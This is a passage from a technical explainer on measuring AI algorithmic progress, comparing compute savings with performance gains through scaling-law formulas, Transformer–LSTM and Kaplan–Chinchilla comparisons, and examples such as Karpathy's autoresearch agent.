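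DataComp-LM, a benchmark from 2024, compares sets of training data at fixed training compute. Participants filter and mix text from a shared pool of web pages, while the organisers set the training code, the size of the model and the number of training tokens. The benchmark has several scales, with models from about 400 million to 7 billion parameters. Within a scale, any difference in score comes from the data, apart from random variation between runs. Researchers can also check whether the mixture that scores best at a small scale still does so at a larger one. Willison records that CORE, the set of 22 tests Karpathy used for matching GPT-2, comes from the DataComp-LM paper.

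In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) later had an AI agent run experiments at fixed compute. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, keeps the edit if the result improves, and tries again. It can change the model's design and nearly everything about its training, but not the data or the evaluation. The score is *bits per byte*, a form of the loss that measures the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text. Unlike loss per token, bits per byte allows a fair comparison when the agent changes how the model divides text into tokens.

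Karpathy gives practical reasons for the time limit. Because every experiment takes the same time, the agent can run about 12 an hour, or roughly 100 overnight, and compare any two of them even if their designs differ greatly. If each experiment instead ran until it reached a required score, one with a bad edit might run for hours without reaching it.

The limit is in minutes, however, and a faster chip does more arithmetic in five minutes. Karpathy warns that results from different machines aren't comparable, and that the agent will find the best model for the machine it has. The problem came up when a cloud-software team gave an agent a cluster with two kinds of Nvidia chip. According to one commenter in the Hacker News discussion of *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), the agent noticed that the same method scored better on the H200 chips than on the H100s. It then tried ideas on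 the H100s and checked the best ones on the H200s.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in its first two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied them to a larger model, and this time reported the result as an 11 percent cut in training time. He measured it on the *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* of nanochat, his program for training small chatbots, which ranks entries by how long eight H100s take to beat GPT-2's CORE score. The record was 2.02 hours on 4 March 2026, before the agent's contributions. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that a second round had cut the time from 1.8 hours to 1.65. Together, the two rounds reduced the time by about 18 percent. METR also describes the results as speedups.

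The agent searched for performance gains, but Karpathy published compute savings, or more exactly time savings. The leaderboard doesn't count how far a model's CORE score exceeds GPT-2's 0.2565. In February 2026, a change to nanochat cut the time from 2.91 hours to 2.76 and raised the CORE score from 0.2578 to 0.2602, but only the shorter time counted toward the ranking.

A reader in the same discussion objected that with five-minute runs, the agent would keep a change that speeds up early learning even if it leads to a worse score at the end of a long run. Another reader suggested extrapolating from a curve fitted to each run's progress and occasionally giving rejected ideas a longer trial. The first round is some evidence against the objection, since the 20 changes together still helped in a run that used more than 150 times as much chip time. It doesn't show that each change helped, or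 that the agent didn't discard ideas that would have helped in longer runs.

The agent's work also produced a figure that fits neither measure. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran the program overnight on an internal model and reported a 19 percent performance gain after 37 experiments, according to Kahn. He had asked for both quality and speed, so the percentage could refer to either.

### Comparing methods that share no target

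A compute saving exists only if both methods can reach the target score. Hernandez and Brown had this problem with methods older than AlexNet, and OpenAI's 2026 Parameter Golf contest is a cleaner example. Competitors had ten minutes to train a language model that fit into 16 megabytes, and the lowest bits per byte won. The starting model scored 1.2244. The best accepted entry scored 1.0565 on 1 May 2026, according to CodeSOTA, a site that collects leaderboards. The performance gain is 0.168 bits per byte, or about 14 percent.

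Converting that gain into a compute saving would require knowing how long the starting model must train to reach the winning score of 1.0565. In a run included in the contest documentation on Mintlify, the same design trained for four hours, 24 times the limit, and scored 1.2074, closing about a tenth of the gap. A model this small soon reaches the limit of what it can store, so the starting design may never reach the winning score, however long it trains. The saving would then be infinite or undefined, while the gain is a finite number that anyone can check with ten minutes of training.

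Measuring at fixed compute also suits a developer who has already bought or rented the chips. A company that has reserved a data centre for three months wants the best model it can train in that time, and the performance gain measures how much a new method would add. The company can first compare the new method with its current one at a smaller scale, but it must then assume that the better one stays ahead at full size.

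The measure is also useful when training compute stops growing. Epoch AI observes that over the year before its 2026 explainer, AI capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. A researcher can read that improvement almost directly as a performance gain. Expressing it as a compute saving would require extrapolating the previous year's scaling curve.

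## Converting one measure into the other

Anyone who knows the slope of the scaling curves can turn a performance gain into a compute saving, or the reverse. The conversion is simplest when performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

P = k ln C + b

In the equation P = k ln C + b, P is performance, C is training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the performance gained per e-fold increase in compute, and b sets the height of the line. Suppose a new method has a higher b than the old one and the same k.

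At any fixed level of compute, k ln C is the same for both methods, so the performance gain is Δb, the height of the new line minus the height of the old one.

To find the compute saving, suppose the old method reaches some score with compute C₁ and the new method reaches the same score with C₂. Then

k ln C₁ + b₁ = k ln C₂ + b₂

Rearranging gives ln(C₁/C₂) = Δb/k, so the saving is

C₁/C₂ = exp(Δb/k)

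where exp(x) means e raised to the power x. Going the other way, the gain is k times the natural logarithm of the saving.

In the invented example, performance rises 5 points with every tenfold increase in compute, so k is 5/ln 10, or about 2.17. A gain of 5 points therefore converts to a compute saving of exp(5/2.17), a factor of 10, as the table showed. The slope and the exponential have to use the same base. Using 5 as k would give a factor of 2.7 instead.

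Ho, Denain and colleagues use this formula for their preferred estimate. They first fitted a line to capability and compute within each Llama family, because the models in a family share their algorithms and data. Averaging the three slopes gave k = 0.168. They then calculated b for every model as its capability minus k ln C. Among the frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) = 5.9 a year, which they round to six.

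### How much the slope matters

The saving is very sensitive to the slope k, because k divides the gain inside an exponent. If the gain stays at 0.297 units a year, the Llama 2 slope of 0.20 gives a saving of 4.4-fold a year, and the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12 gives 12-fold. The published savings for the two families are even further apart, at 4-fold and 20-fold.

The extra spread arises because the slope also changes the estimate of the gain. Of the 0.55 units a year by which frontier capability rose, bigger compute budgets account for k times the yearly growth in ln C, and the rest is Δb. A flatter slope credits less of the rise to compute and more to methods, and the formula then divides that larger gain by a smaller k. The paper's central estimates imply that compute budgets grew about 4.5-fold a year. If so, both effects fit into one approximate formula:

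yearly saving ≈ exp(0.55/k) / 4.5

The numerator is the yearly growth in effective compute, and dividing it by 4.5 removes the growth in actual compute. For slopes of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.12, the formula gives savings of 3.5-fold, 4.7-fold and 22-fold, close to the published values of 4, 5 and 20.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the flat Llama 3.1 slope is right. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of it. They can't explain why it is so much lower than the other two, and as far as they know Meta didn't distil the smaller Llama 3.1 models. They kept it because they had no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, the average slope would be 0.19 and the approximate formula would give a saving of about fourfold a year instead of sixfold. Each family's line is fitted to only four models.

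Using more models doesn't solve the problem. When Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted one line to every model with a compute estimate, they got a slope of 0.22 and a saving of 2.7-fold a year at the frontier, with a 95 percent interval from 1.1 to 6.5. They expect this slope to be too steep, because when models of all ages are fitted together, some of the gain from better methods shows up as an effect of compute. Their regression on compute and release date gave a 20-fold saving a year, with an interval from 7 to 40. The matching gain was 0.37 units a year, which implies a slope of about 0.12. With the central slope of 0.168, the same gain would convert to a ninefold saving.

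Even rounding affects the result, so two researchers could agree on the performance gain to two decimal places and still report quite different savings. The published figures for Llama 3.1, a gain of 0.40 and a slope of 0.12, convert to a 28-fold saving, whereas the paper reports 20-fold. A slope of 0.125 would give about 25-fold.

### Converting the gap between two models

The same conversion can start from a single pair of models, such as GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which differ in MMLU score but not in training compute. Epoch AI's explainer estimates how much compute a model of the older kind would need to match gpt-oss-20b, using the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU score among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. Spread over the time between the two releases, the compute saving is between twofold and fivefold a year.

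The models came out about five years apart, so a compute saving of twofold to fivefold per year compounds to a total saving of about 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

At least two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions. The compute that gpt-oss-20b uses to reason during the test makes the saving look too large. The slope comes from GPT models whose methods also improved from one to the next, which makes the line too steep and the saving look too small. The line is too steep for the same reason when Ho, Denain and colleagues pool all their models. Nobody has measured which error is bigger.

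The metric also complicates the conversion, because MMLU scores stop at 100 percent and a straight line can describe them only over a limited range. Epoch AI suggests that a straight line fits a capability index or the logarithm of the time horizon better than it fits the score on a single benchmark.

### When the curve flattens

A new method can save the same factor of compute and gain the same number of points at every budget only if the old method's score, plotted against the logarithm of compute, is a straight line, apart from oddities such as a line with a regular ripple in it. The new method's curve then runs parallel to the old one. On this plot, a constant saving moves the old curve a fixed distance to the left, and a constant gain moves it a fixed distance up. The two shifts produce the same curve only if the old curve rises by the same amount over every step of that horizontal length,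 which a steadily flattening or steepening curve doesn't do.

Language-model loss doesn't behave like this. The best-known fit comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper and usually goes by the name Chinchilla, after a model they trained. It uses the formula with one term for model size and one for data, with an irreducible loss of 1.69 nats and exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. When a developer divides compute between the two in the best way, the number of parameters grows in proportion to C^0.45 and the amount of data in proportion to C^0.55. Both terms then shrink at the same rate, by about C^0.154, so the whole reducible loss follows a single power of compute. Gundlach and colleagues work this out as a formula for the compute needed to reach a given loss. Solved for the loss L, it reads:

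L = 1.69 + (5.4 × 10¹⁹ / C)^(1/6.5)

At 10²² FLOP this gives a loss of 2.138 nats, and at 10²³ FLOP it gives 2.004. A new method that always has the same effect as ten times the compute would therefore lower the loss by 0.134 nats at 10²² FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the same tenfold saving lowers it by only 0.046 nats, about a third as much. The third column of the table shows the decline.

The fourth column instead holds the performance gain fixed at a 0.05-nat reduction in loss and shows how much extra compute the old method would need to match the new one.

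| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method's loss (nats) | Gain if the saving is always tenfold (nats) | Saving if the gain is always 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.138 | 0.134 | 2.2× |
| 10²³ | 2.004 | 0.094 | 3.1× |
| 10²⁴ | 1.911 | 0.066 | 5.3× |
| 10²⁵ | 1.845 | 0.046 | 13× |
| 10²⁶ | 1.799 | 0.032 | 55× |

The same flattening curve can make a new method appear to be fading or continually improving, depending on the column. An analyst who followed the third method as budgets grew from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP could correctly report either a steady tenfold saving in compute or a three-quarters fall in performance gain.

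A gain in nats can't stay constant indefinitely as compute grows. At about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the method in the last column would reach the irreducible loss of 1.69 nats, and the gain would have to shrink. A constant compute saving has no such limit, because the corresponding gain in nats shrinks as the loss approaches 1.69.

Measuring performance in a different unit can turn its curve against compute into a straight line. In the Chinchilla formula, the logarithm of the reducible loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold compute saving cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent at any budget. This is one reason a method may look scale-dependent on one metric and not on another. Ho, Denain and colleagues find that their capability index rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a method whose gain in nats shrinks as compute grows could still give a steady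 gain on the index.

The conversion also depends on the estimated irreducible loss, especially when models' losses are close to it. Suppose a new method lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.95 nats. If the irreducible loss is 1.69, the old method would need 3.1 times the compute to match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues cite a later analysis of the Chinchilla data that estimated the irreducible loss at 1.8. With that estimate and the same exponent, the multiple rises to 6.5. Refitting the exponent would change the figure again.

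### Small gains and the local slope

When the line is curved, a researcher can still convert a small gain by using the slope at one budget. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues do this in their study of language models up to 2023. They calculate how much the loss falls when a developer doubles the compute budget and splits it optimally between model size and data. They then work out that better methods take 8.6 months to lower the loss by the same amount, almost the same as the 8.4 months they get directly from their formula. Close agreement is expected because their formula makes the saving the same at every scale.

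The shortcut becomes less accurate as the gain spans more doublings of compute. On the Chinchilla curve, doubling compute from 10²² FLOP lowers the loss by 0.045 nats. The shortcut therefore converts a gain of 0.05 nats into 1.1 doublings, or a factor of 2.15, close to the exact factor of 2.16. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a doubling lowers the loss by only 0.016 nats, so the shortcut converts the same gain into 3.2 doublings, or a factor of about 9. The exact factor is 13, because the old method's curve keeps flattening as compute increases.

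Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also convert the Transformer's advantage into compute. They estimate that using a Transformer lowers the reducible loss by 4.6 percent. In their fitted model, an older design would need about 6.6 times the compute to match this reduction at 10²² FLOP, and about 7.2 times at 10²⁵ FLOP. On the Chinchilla curve, the same reduction is equivalent to only about 1.4 times the compute.

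Most of this discrepancy comes from the definition of reducible loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't estimate the irreducible loss from their data, so their preferred model sets it to zero and its 4.6 percent applies to the whole loss. At 10²² FLOP on the Chinchilla curve, 4.6 percent of the whole loss is about 0.1 nats. Reducing the loss by that much through scaling alone would take about five times the compute, which is much closer to their factor of 6.6.

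Converting a performance gain into a compute saving widens the uncertainty. The 95 percent interval for the Transformer's reduction in loss runs from 3.0 to 7.0 percent, so the upper end is a little over twice the lower. The interval for its compute saving at 10²⁵ FLOP runs from 3.3-fold to 45.7-fold, so the upper end is about 14 times the lower.

### Savings at the old score and at the new one

When the curves aren't parallel, the compute saving depends on which score the two methods have to match. In a modified version of the invented example, the new method still scores 55 at 10²² FLOP but gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, while the old method still scores 50 and gains 5. The performance gain at 10²² FLOP is still 5 points.

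At the new method's score of 55, the old method needs 10²³ FLOP, so the saving is tenfold. At the old method's score of 50, the new method needs about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, half a tenfold step below 10²², so the saving is about 3.2-fold. The conversion formula gives both answers. It uses the old method's slope for the saving at the new score, because that saving depends on how much more compute the old method needs to reach 55, and the new method's slope for the saving at the old score, because that one depends on how much less compute the new method needs to reach 50.

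If the curves bend, the compute saving can depend on the loss at which it is measured, even when the vertical gap between the curves is the same everywhere. With a constant gain of 0.05 nats on the Chinchilla curve, a researcher at 10²⁵ FLOP would find a 13-fold saving at the new method's loss and a 6-fold saving at the old method's.

The gap could be much larger for a very different kind of AI. In an online discussion of forecasts, one writer imagined a new approach in which every doubling of compute raised capability as much as a thousandfold increase (about ten doublings) does today. An improvement worth a factor of 10¹⁰ in compute on the old curve would then be worth only about a factor of 10 on the new one. The writer's point was that the measured growth in effective compute could depend heavily on which curve is used.

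Some published estimates compare methods at the new score and others at the old one. The four-step recipe from Davidson and colleagues and Epoch AI's conversion for gpt-oss-20b both use the new score. Hernandez and Brown measured their 44-fold compute saving at the old score, AlexNet's.

Hernandez and Brown define effective compute by imagining that researchers scale up the methods of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, until they match the systems of 2018. This definition calls for the compute saved at the 2018 systems' score, but the calculation uses the 25-fold saving at AlexNet's score because they had no better estimate.

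They thought the methods behind new capabilities, which this figure leaves out, might add another factor of 100 or more. For example, they guessed that scaling up DQN, a 2013 method that learned to play video games, until it matched DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo did. They had first considered defining effective compute by what an elite team in 2012 could have done with an enormous budget, but nobody could observe that, so they dropped the definition.

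Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, show how much the target can matter on ImageNet. They fitted a formula to published results and used it to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given *top-1 accuracy* fell. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's single best guess is right. The table gives their halving times and the yearly saving each implies.

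| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Time for the compute needed to halve (months) | Yearly compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

AlexNet scored about 63 percent on this measure, and the best models trained on ImageNet alone had reached about 87 percent by 2021. Targets between 60 and 80 percent give similar estimates, which fits Hernandez and Brown's finding that their two targets gave similar rates. Near the best scores of the day, the estimate becomes very unstable. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that an easy target makes better methods look less important, because old models can soon reach it through scaling alone, and that a hard target makes methods seem to explain almost all progress. They think AlexNet's low score partly explains why Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16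 months, while Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate is nine months.

### Savings that don't exist

According to Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the 250,000-fold saving is so large because it is measured at a score close to the highest the 2012 methods could reach with any amount of compute. The formula predicts accuracy by multiplying a term for compute by a term for data, each between 0 and 1. With unlimited compute, the compute term reaches 1 and the data term alone sets the ceiling. For AlexNet's training set and the methods of 2012, their fitted numbers put that ceiling at about 86 percent. By the formula, no amount of compute would have taken the 2012 methods to 88 percent on those images, so the compute saving of any later model that scored 88 percent is undefined. The ceiling is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for the fitted number behind it allows anything from about 77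 to 91 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against using the formula far outside the range of their data.

The same question came up in an online discussion of Hernandez and Brown's experiment. One reader wanted to see the reverse test, measuring how long older record-holding models would have to train to match the current best model. The reader doubted that this would work at all, and wondered whether AlexNet could become as good as a modern classifier without an astronomical amount of training. The reader compared the original experiment to asking at what age someone with an IQ of 150 can do what an adult with an IQ of 70 can do, and thought it would be more interesting to ask how long it would take to make up for the difference.

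Taken literally, the reverse test would fail. AlexNet's accuracy had almost stopped rising by the end of its training, so many more passes through the same images would have added little. A fairer version would let the old method use a larger network and more data as the compute budget grows, as Hernandez and Brown's definition of effective compute allows. That version might succeed, but it would take a lot of compute, and the amount would rise steeply as the target approached the old method's ceiling. If a run fell short, it would be unclear whether the method needed more compute or could never reach the target.

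Gundlach and colleagues allow for undefined savings in their definition of the compute-equivalent gain. In their own tests of small changes to a Transformer, they avoided undefined savings by setting the target at 5.3 nats, the lowest loss that every version reached. This is safe if the saving is the same at every target, as they argue it is for those changes, but it would miss the effect of a change that mattered only at lower losses.

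Davidson and colleagues put a lower bound on the saving at the new score without using a slope or an extrapolation. If a model with the new technique beats a larger model without it, the saving must be at least the ratio of their training compute. Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. The saving on those tests is therefore at least about 20-fold, even if no model without tools could match Toolformer. The bound assumes that GPT-3 is a fair example of what scaling alone would have achieved, although a different company built it with a different training recipe.

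These lower bounds can become enormous where extra compute barely helps. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's InstructGPT training, which uses human examples and preferences to teach a model to follow instructions, improved instruction following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold would have. On many other language tests, it was equivalent to no extra compute. The 3,900 figure is probably so high in large part because models that only predict text improve slowly at following instructions as they grow, so matching even a modest gain would take far more compute.

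## When a method's advantage grows with scale

The compute that a scale-dependent method saves changes with the size of the training run, so a saving measured in a small experiment doesn't apply to a large one. The best-studied example is the Transformer, which replaced the LSTM in language modelling around 2017 and 2018.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an early attempt at the University of Chicago to sort advances by how their benefit changes with scale. The team called an advance compute-independent if it helped at any scale, and compute-dependent if it helped little, or even hurt, until the compute budget was large. On a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, three compute-independent advances together reduced the compute needed about 3.5-fold. For the Transformer at large scale, the team cites savings of 10-fold to 50-fold.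 But it ran its own tests at only one model size and sorted the advances partly from the literature, so its experiments couldn't measure how savings change with scale. One of the three advances, FlashAttention, makes attention run faster on a chip without reducing the number of operations.

### LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes

Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of scale directly by training LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. They trained every model on the same collection of web text. Each model got 40 tokens per parameter, twice what Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. Each design's scaling curve shows the lowest loss it reached at each level of compute.

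A poorly trained LSTM would have made the Transformer look better than it is, so the team tried to train the LSTM well. They searched for the best learning rate for each design at 11 sizes. They used single-layer LSTMs because two layers did worse at every size. They also left out dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it memorising its data. In a small LSTM, leaving it out lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 nats.

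They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and fitted a curve to each design's results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

The exponents set how fast the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows. A tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 14 percent for the LSTM and 19 percent for the Transformer. The Transformer therefore saves more compute at lower target losses. Gundlach and colleagues find that it needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times less to reach 4.4 nats.

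The advantage of most other improvements they tested grew much less with scale. They trained an older style of Transformer with four post-2017 changes reversed, including newer ways of encoding each token's position and of keeping the network's internal numbers in a stable range. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and they conclude that the four changes save compute by about the same factor at every size. The rounded fits do imply that the saving grows from about 1.2-fold at 10¹⁷ FLOP to 2-fold at 10²², but this growth is far smaller than that of the Transformer's lead over the LSTM.

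The four changes together also saved only 1.33-fold in compute, although multiplying their separate savings gives 3.55-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing one change at a time to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might do worse there than it did in the Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each part matters.

### Both measures on the fitted curves

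The fitted formulas give both measures at any compute budget. The curves aren't parallel, so the compute saving depends on the loss at which it is measured. The table therefore shows the saving at both the LSTM's loss and the Transformer's.

| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM loss (nats) | Transformer loss (nats) | Performance gain (nats) | Cut in reducible loss | Saving at the LSTM's loss | Saving at the Transformer's loss |
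|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 4.78 | 4.16 | 0.62 | 22% | 14× | 37× |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 3.73 | 0.64 | 26% | 26× | 91× |
| 10¹⁹ | 4.02 | 3.37 | 0.64 | 30% | 49× | 220× |
| 10²⁰ | 3.71 | 3.09 | 0.62 | 34% | 94× | 540× |
| 10²¹ | 3.46 | 2.86 | 0.59 | 38% | 180× | 1,300× |
| 10²² | 3.23 | 2.68 | 0.56 | 42% | 340× | 3,200× |

From 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP, the Transformer's compute saving in reaching the LSTM's loss rises about 25-fold, while its gain in nats at fixed compute rises slightly and then falls below where it started. The Transformer's advantage therefore appears to grow greatly when measured by compute saved, but to hold steady or begin to shrink when measured by nats gained.

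The saving grows because the exponents differ. If the LSTM uses compute C, the Transformer can match its loss with compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The saving, which is the LSTM's compute divided by the Transformer's, is therefore proportional to about C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies it by about 1.9. If the exponents were equal, the saving would be the same at every budget.

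The gain in nats shrinks because both curves approach the same floor of 1.9 nats, but the gap almost doubles as a share of the reducible loss. The compute saving and the performance gain always give the same ranking of the two designs at a given budget, because both curves fall as compute grows. If the Transformer has the lower loss at some budget, it can reach the LSTM's loss with less compute.

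Most of the table is extrapolation. By the usual formula, the largest Transformer used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the last row, at 10²² FLOP, describes a run about 50,000 times larger. The published exponents are also rounded to three decimal places, so at losses of 5.3 and 4.4 nats the formulas give savings of 6.8-fold and 25-fold instead of the published 7.9 and 29. At 10²² FLOP, rounding alone could put the compute saved in matching the LSTM's loss anywhere from about 200-fold to 560-fold.

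Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolate, and put the Transformer's saving at about 77-fold for 2017 compute budgets and 352-fold for 2023 budgets, which they take to be 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The 352-fold figure is close to the table's 340-fold only by coincidence, because it describes the older style of Transformer, with compute divided between model size and data by a rule that developers have since dropped. The older style's fitted curve gives a saving of about 1,400-fold at the Transformer's loss, and allowing for the inefficient rule reduces this to about 380-fold, close to the published 352-fold.

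### From Kaplan scaling to Chinchilla scaling

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the rule that developers later dropped. It puts most of any extra compute into a bigger model, so parameters grow in proportion to C^0.73 and data in proportion to C^0.27, where C is training compute. The 2022 rule from Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called Chinchilla scaling, divides extra compute almost evenly between parameters and data. With 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan rule produces a model with about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule produces one with about 5 billion parameters trained on 320 billion tokens.

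Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule to experiments on small models, a parameter count that left out the part of the model that stores its vocabulary, and a warm-up period of the same length in every run.

Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the cost of the error. They take the Chinchilla formula for loss as correct, calculate the loss that the Kaplan rule would give at each budget, and then find how much compute the Chinchilla rule needs to match it. The same formulas also give the performance gain:

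| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss under the Kaplan rule (nats) | Loss under the Chinchilla rule (nats) | Performance gain (nats) | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.987 | 2.986 | 0.002 | 1.0× |
| 10²⁰ | 2.628 | 2.600 | 0.028 | 1.2× |
| 10²² | 2.231 | 2.138 | 0.093 | 3.4× |
| 10²⁴ | 2.034 | 1.911 | 0.122 | 18× |
| 10²⁶ | 1.920 | 1.799 | 0.121 | 130× |

The two rules give almost the same result at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but their results diverge at larger scales. Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute saved at a fixed score grows about sevenfold, while the performance gained at fixed compute stays at 0.12 nats.

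The saving keeps growing because the Kaplan rule adds data too slowly. At large budgets, the data term in the Chinchilla formula makes up nearly all of the reducible loss under the Kaplan rule, and it falls by only 16 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same increase cuts the whole reducible loss by about 30 percent.

A lab training a model with 10²⁰ FLOP would barely have noticed the difference. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks this is one reason the mistake lasted until 2022. It did little harm until training runs became huge, and finding it required many expensive runs.

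Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. This assumes that developers used the Kaplan rule before 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterwards, but for many models nobody outside the company knows how it balanced model size against training data.

### The choice of reference method

Gundlach and colleagues multiply the separate savings to get a total of about 3,360-fold over an LSTM at 2023 budgets. The switch to Transformers contributes 352-fold, the better scaling rule 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. The savings from the first two depend on scale, and together they account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same improvements might reduce compute only about 20-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold saving for the same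 years, 6.5 times the 3,360-fold total.

If a method's saving grows with compute, measured progress can continue after researchers stop inventing new methods. Byrnes imagines that developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger until 2025. If the Transformer's saving over the LSTM were ten times larger at the 2025 scale than at the 2018 scale, an analyst comparing each year's models with LSTMs would report an extra tenfold algorithmic gain, about 40 percent a year, although the algorithms hadn't changed.

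Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Every model in the series is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which they assume needs half the compute of an ordinary (*dense*) Transformer at any scale. The compute saved relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while the saving relative to dense Transformers stays twofold. The saving over LSTMs could therefore keep rising exponentially even if next year's models use compute no better than this year's.

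The 63 percent comes almost entirely from growth in training budgets, which they estimate at 4.1-fold a year. With that growth, the rounded fits give 48 percent a year if the target is the LSTM's loss and 73 percent if it is the Transformer's. A performance gain also needs a reference method, but in this case the choice would cause less confusion because, by the fitted curves, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM in nats changes little as budgets grow.

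How much scale-dependence can explain also depends on the reference method. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, even though the two designs have a lot in common. Epoch AI offers scale-dependence as one explanation, but GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't account for any of the difference. The better scaling rule (about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP), mixture-of-experts (twofold) and the smaller changes (1.3-fold) together give about a 50-fold gain. Either better data accounts for much of the remaining difference, or efficiency improved by much less than tenfold a year.

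### How much the extrapolation can bear

The total of 3,360-fold depends heavily on the small gap between the exponents 0.067 and 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap 25 percent wider and narrower. When they kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had measurements, and changed only the slope beyond that point, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the exponent and left the rest of the formula alone, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The first range is more informative because the second test also changes the predicted losses at scales where the team had data. In both tests, the Transformer and the better scaling rule still accounted for most of the total.

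A 25 percent error is much larger than the statistical uncertainty in the fits, which is at most 0.001 for each exponent. The team worries more about errors from the settings, the data and the estimate of the irreducible loss. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. An LSTM tuned as thoroughly as the Transformer at every size might have a steeper curve, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage at large scale.

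The Transformer's exponent isn't settled either. A separate study using the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) found values from 0.092 to 0.106, which agrees well with 0.093. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with much larger models and different data. At 10²² FLOP, the fit from small models predicts a Transformer loss of 2.68 nats, while their Chinchilla formula predicts 2.14. Different text and tokenizers could explain some of this gap, but it is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from such small models.

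Epoch AI objects to the extrapolation on similar grounds. Anson Ho calls it "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude, and notes that the saving could grow at a different rate at larger scales. He still finds the result plausible, partly because researchers have known for some time that some designs scale better than others. He would like to see the experiment repeated with more compute.

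The published figures have also changed between versions of the study. An earlier version extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the budget assumed for 2025. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, summarised that version and credited the two scale-dependent changes with 91 percent of the gains. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, takes its numbers from the same version. It reports a 21,400-fold saving between 2017 and 2025, but only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought converts these to efficiency doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. The latest version of the study stops at 2023 budgets and gives a 3,360-fold saving, so the older figures are out of date. The gap between 21,400 and 155 still illustrates how much of the measured progress came from larger budgets.

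Byrnes broadly accepts the explanation but thought it accounted for too much. The study seemed to explain all the progress that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had measured, even though it left out techniques that let models read much longer texts, which should have contributed something, so he suspected small errors elsewhere. The study's latest version leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could include the contribution of those techniques. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, add up to less than tenfold.

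### Mixture-of-experts models

The twofold compute saving that Gundlach and colleagues assign to mixture-of-experts models may be too low and may not be constant. These models replace part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. This lets a model have many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. The team took the twofold figure from earlier comparisons instead of training such models, because the method is hard to test at small scale.

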